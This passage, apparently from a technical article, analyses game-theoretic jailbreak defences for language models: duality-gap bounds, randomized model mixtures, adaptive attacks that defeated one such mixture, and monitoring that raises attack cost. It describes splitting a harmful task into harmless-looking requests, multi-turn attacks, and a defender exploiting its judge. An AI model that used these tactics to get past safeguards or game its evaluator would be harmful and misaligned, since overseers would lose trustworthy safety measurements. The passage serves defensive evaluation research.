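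The developer would have to run 1,250 filters on every prompt, and most of them would also have to let each harmless request through. The hardest condition to check is the starting assumption that every possible prompt fails at least 80% of the time. The method also needs outputs that can be counted as votes, such as "allow" and "block", because a set of free-text answers has no majority. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that the case for randomness itself is stronger when there are more than two possible labels.

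### A failed search looks like a safe model

To measure a duality gap, a developer searches for the best attack on the defence and for the best defence against the attacks. If these searches return $\hat a$ and $\hat d$, the measured gap is

$$\hat g=M(x,\hat a)-M(\hat d,y)\;\le\;g.$$

If the search misses the best attack, the first term is too small, and if it misses the best defence, the second is too large. The measured gap is therefore only a lower bound on the true gap, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but when a search finds no attack, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

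Pinot and colleagues' experiment is an example. On CIFAR-10, their mixture was right on 55% of attacked images, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained model. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the mixture with several kinds of network and tested it with a new attack. These are the results for one of them:

| Defence | Attack | Images classified correctly |
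|---|---|---|
| Single adversarially trained model | standard | 45.7% |
| Mixture of two models | standard, adapted to mixtures | 61.1% |
| Mixture of two models | new | 40.7% |

The adapted attack was designed to raise the average loss of the two models. This can produce a compromise between a change that fools one model and a change that fools the other, and the compromise may fool neither. The new attack targets the models one at a time and keeps a change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. Under this attack, the best mixture gave all the weight to the adversarially trained model, so mixing had no benefit.

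Giving the old attack more computation did not expose the problem. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran it with ten random restarts, the mixture's measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%, so a developer who looked only at this test would have thought the defence was stronger than before. Similarly, in adaptive tests of language models in 2025 and 2026, many defences that had looked strong against fixed collections of attacks failed against attackers who tailored their search to each defence.

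Random testing cannot make up for a poor search. If 300 prompts drawn at random from a source all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of prompts from that source would succeed. This does not limit how damaging the worst prompt could be, because the source may almost never produce it.

### Learned best responses

Martin and Sandholm propose training a model to estimate best responses, for games in which nobody can compute them exactly. They use the estimates to reduce the duality gap, and they have two versions:

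- A best-response function is a neural network that takes the players' current strategies as input and returns a response for each player.
- A best-response ensemble keeps several candidate responses for each player and uses whichever does best.

In both versions, training adjusts the responses to increase the estimated gap and the strategies to reduce it. A best-response function can store different replies to different strategies, so it doesn't have to relearn a reply when the opponent returns to an earlier strategy. In the ensemble, if one candidate is always the best, the others never train, so Martin and Sandholm let every candidate learn, with more weight on the better ones.

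An attacker that can test drafts, as GPT-Red can, resembles a best-response function because the attack it sends depends on the defender it faces. But Martin and Sandholm tested their methods on continuous games and image generation, not on language models.

Even a good estimator can only find responses it can represent, so its estimate is a lower bound on the true gap. Using the same estimator for training and testing is risky because the defender can lower the estimated gap by moving to a strategy whose weaknesses the estimator misses. It is safer to test with several newly trained attackers, preferably using different search methods, and report the highest success rate any of them reaches.

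### Outside the game

The bound of $v+g$ covers only the prompts in the game. If the game contains only single text messages, the bound doesn't cover images or attacks spread over a conversation. In a conversation, the attacker chooses a whole plan for what to send after each possible reply, and a defence that resists every opening message may still fail on the fifth message. An attacker could also split a harmful task into several requests that each look harmless. If the payoff is calculated separately for each exchange, none of these requests counts as a successful attack.

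The bound also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the judge recognises a share $c$ of the harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. A measured success rate of 1% then means a true rate of $1\%/c$, which is 1.1% if $c=0.9$ and 2% if $c=0.5$. This correction works only if $c$ is the same for every prompt. If the defender has learned to exploit the judge, $c$ could be close to zero on some prompts, and the measured rate on those prompts would be close to zero no matter how often attacks succeeded.

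*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that developers could train two reward models on different features and watch for a sudden divergence between them as a possible warning sign of such exploitation.

### Convergence and averages

The agenda raises two further limits in its discussion of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well. Both also apply to prompt attacks. The first is that a safety proof about a game's equilibrium holds only if training has converged sufficiently. No published system for training an attacker and a defender together has been shown to converge sufficiently for language models.

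Second, regret bounds are averages, so single errors can still occur. Over 350 rounds, an average regret of 0.1 is consistent with 35 rounds of complete failure if the defender matches the best fixed defence in the other 315. The bound on the average defence has the same weakness. If one stored model in ten always fails on a certain prompt and the other nine never do, the mixture meets a failure limit of 0.1 on that prompt, but a user who draws the tenth model still gets the harmful response.

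For some harms, even one such response is too many. AISI asks whether researchers could prove a bound on the probability that a jailbreak still succeeds when a model checks its own output, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

### Raising the cost of an attack

A small limit on the success of each attempt is still valuable if the attacker can't retry for free. Suppose that the developer detects each failed attempt with probability $q$ and then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds before this happens with probability

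$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

The table compares this with an attacker who gets 100 attempts without any detection.

| Success per attempt | 100 attempts, no detection | 10% of failures detected | 50% of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 71% | 33% |
| 1% | 63% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, detecting one failed attempt in ten cuts the attacker's overall chance from 63% to about 9%. If each attempt has a 20% chance, the overall chance is still 71% with the same monitoring. Robustness and monitoring therefore work best together. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can easily open new accounts, because each account gives them another chance.

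Fresh draws also make a working jailbreak less useful to other people. A prompt that reliably breaks a single released model works for everyone who copies it. Against a mixture with a worst-case attack success rate of 1%, a copied prompt succeeds at most 1% of the time, and each person who uses it bears the consequences of their own failed attempts.

The attacker's half of an approximate solution also gives a lower limit on the worst-case attack success rate. After 100 rounds of fictitious play in the game with A and B, the attacker's average strategy succeeds at least 18.6% of the time against either defence, so no mixture of the two can bring the worst case below 18.6%. A developer with 1,000 fixed defences could check such a limit by testing the attacker's mixture on each defence, without searching for new attacks. If the limit is too high, changing the weights of the existing defences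 won't be enough, and the developer has to add a new kind of defence.
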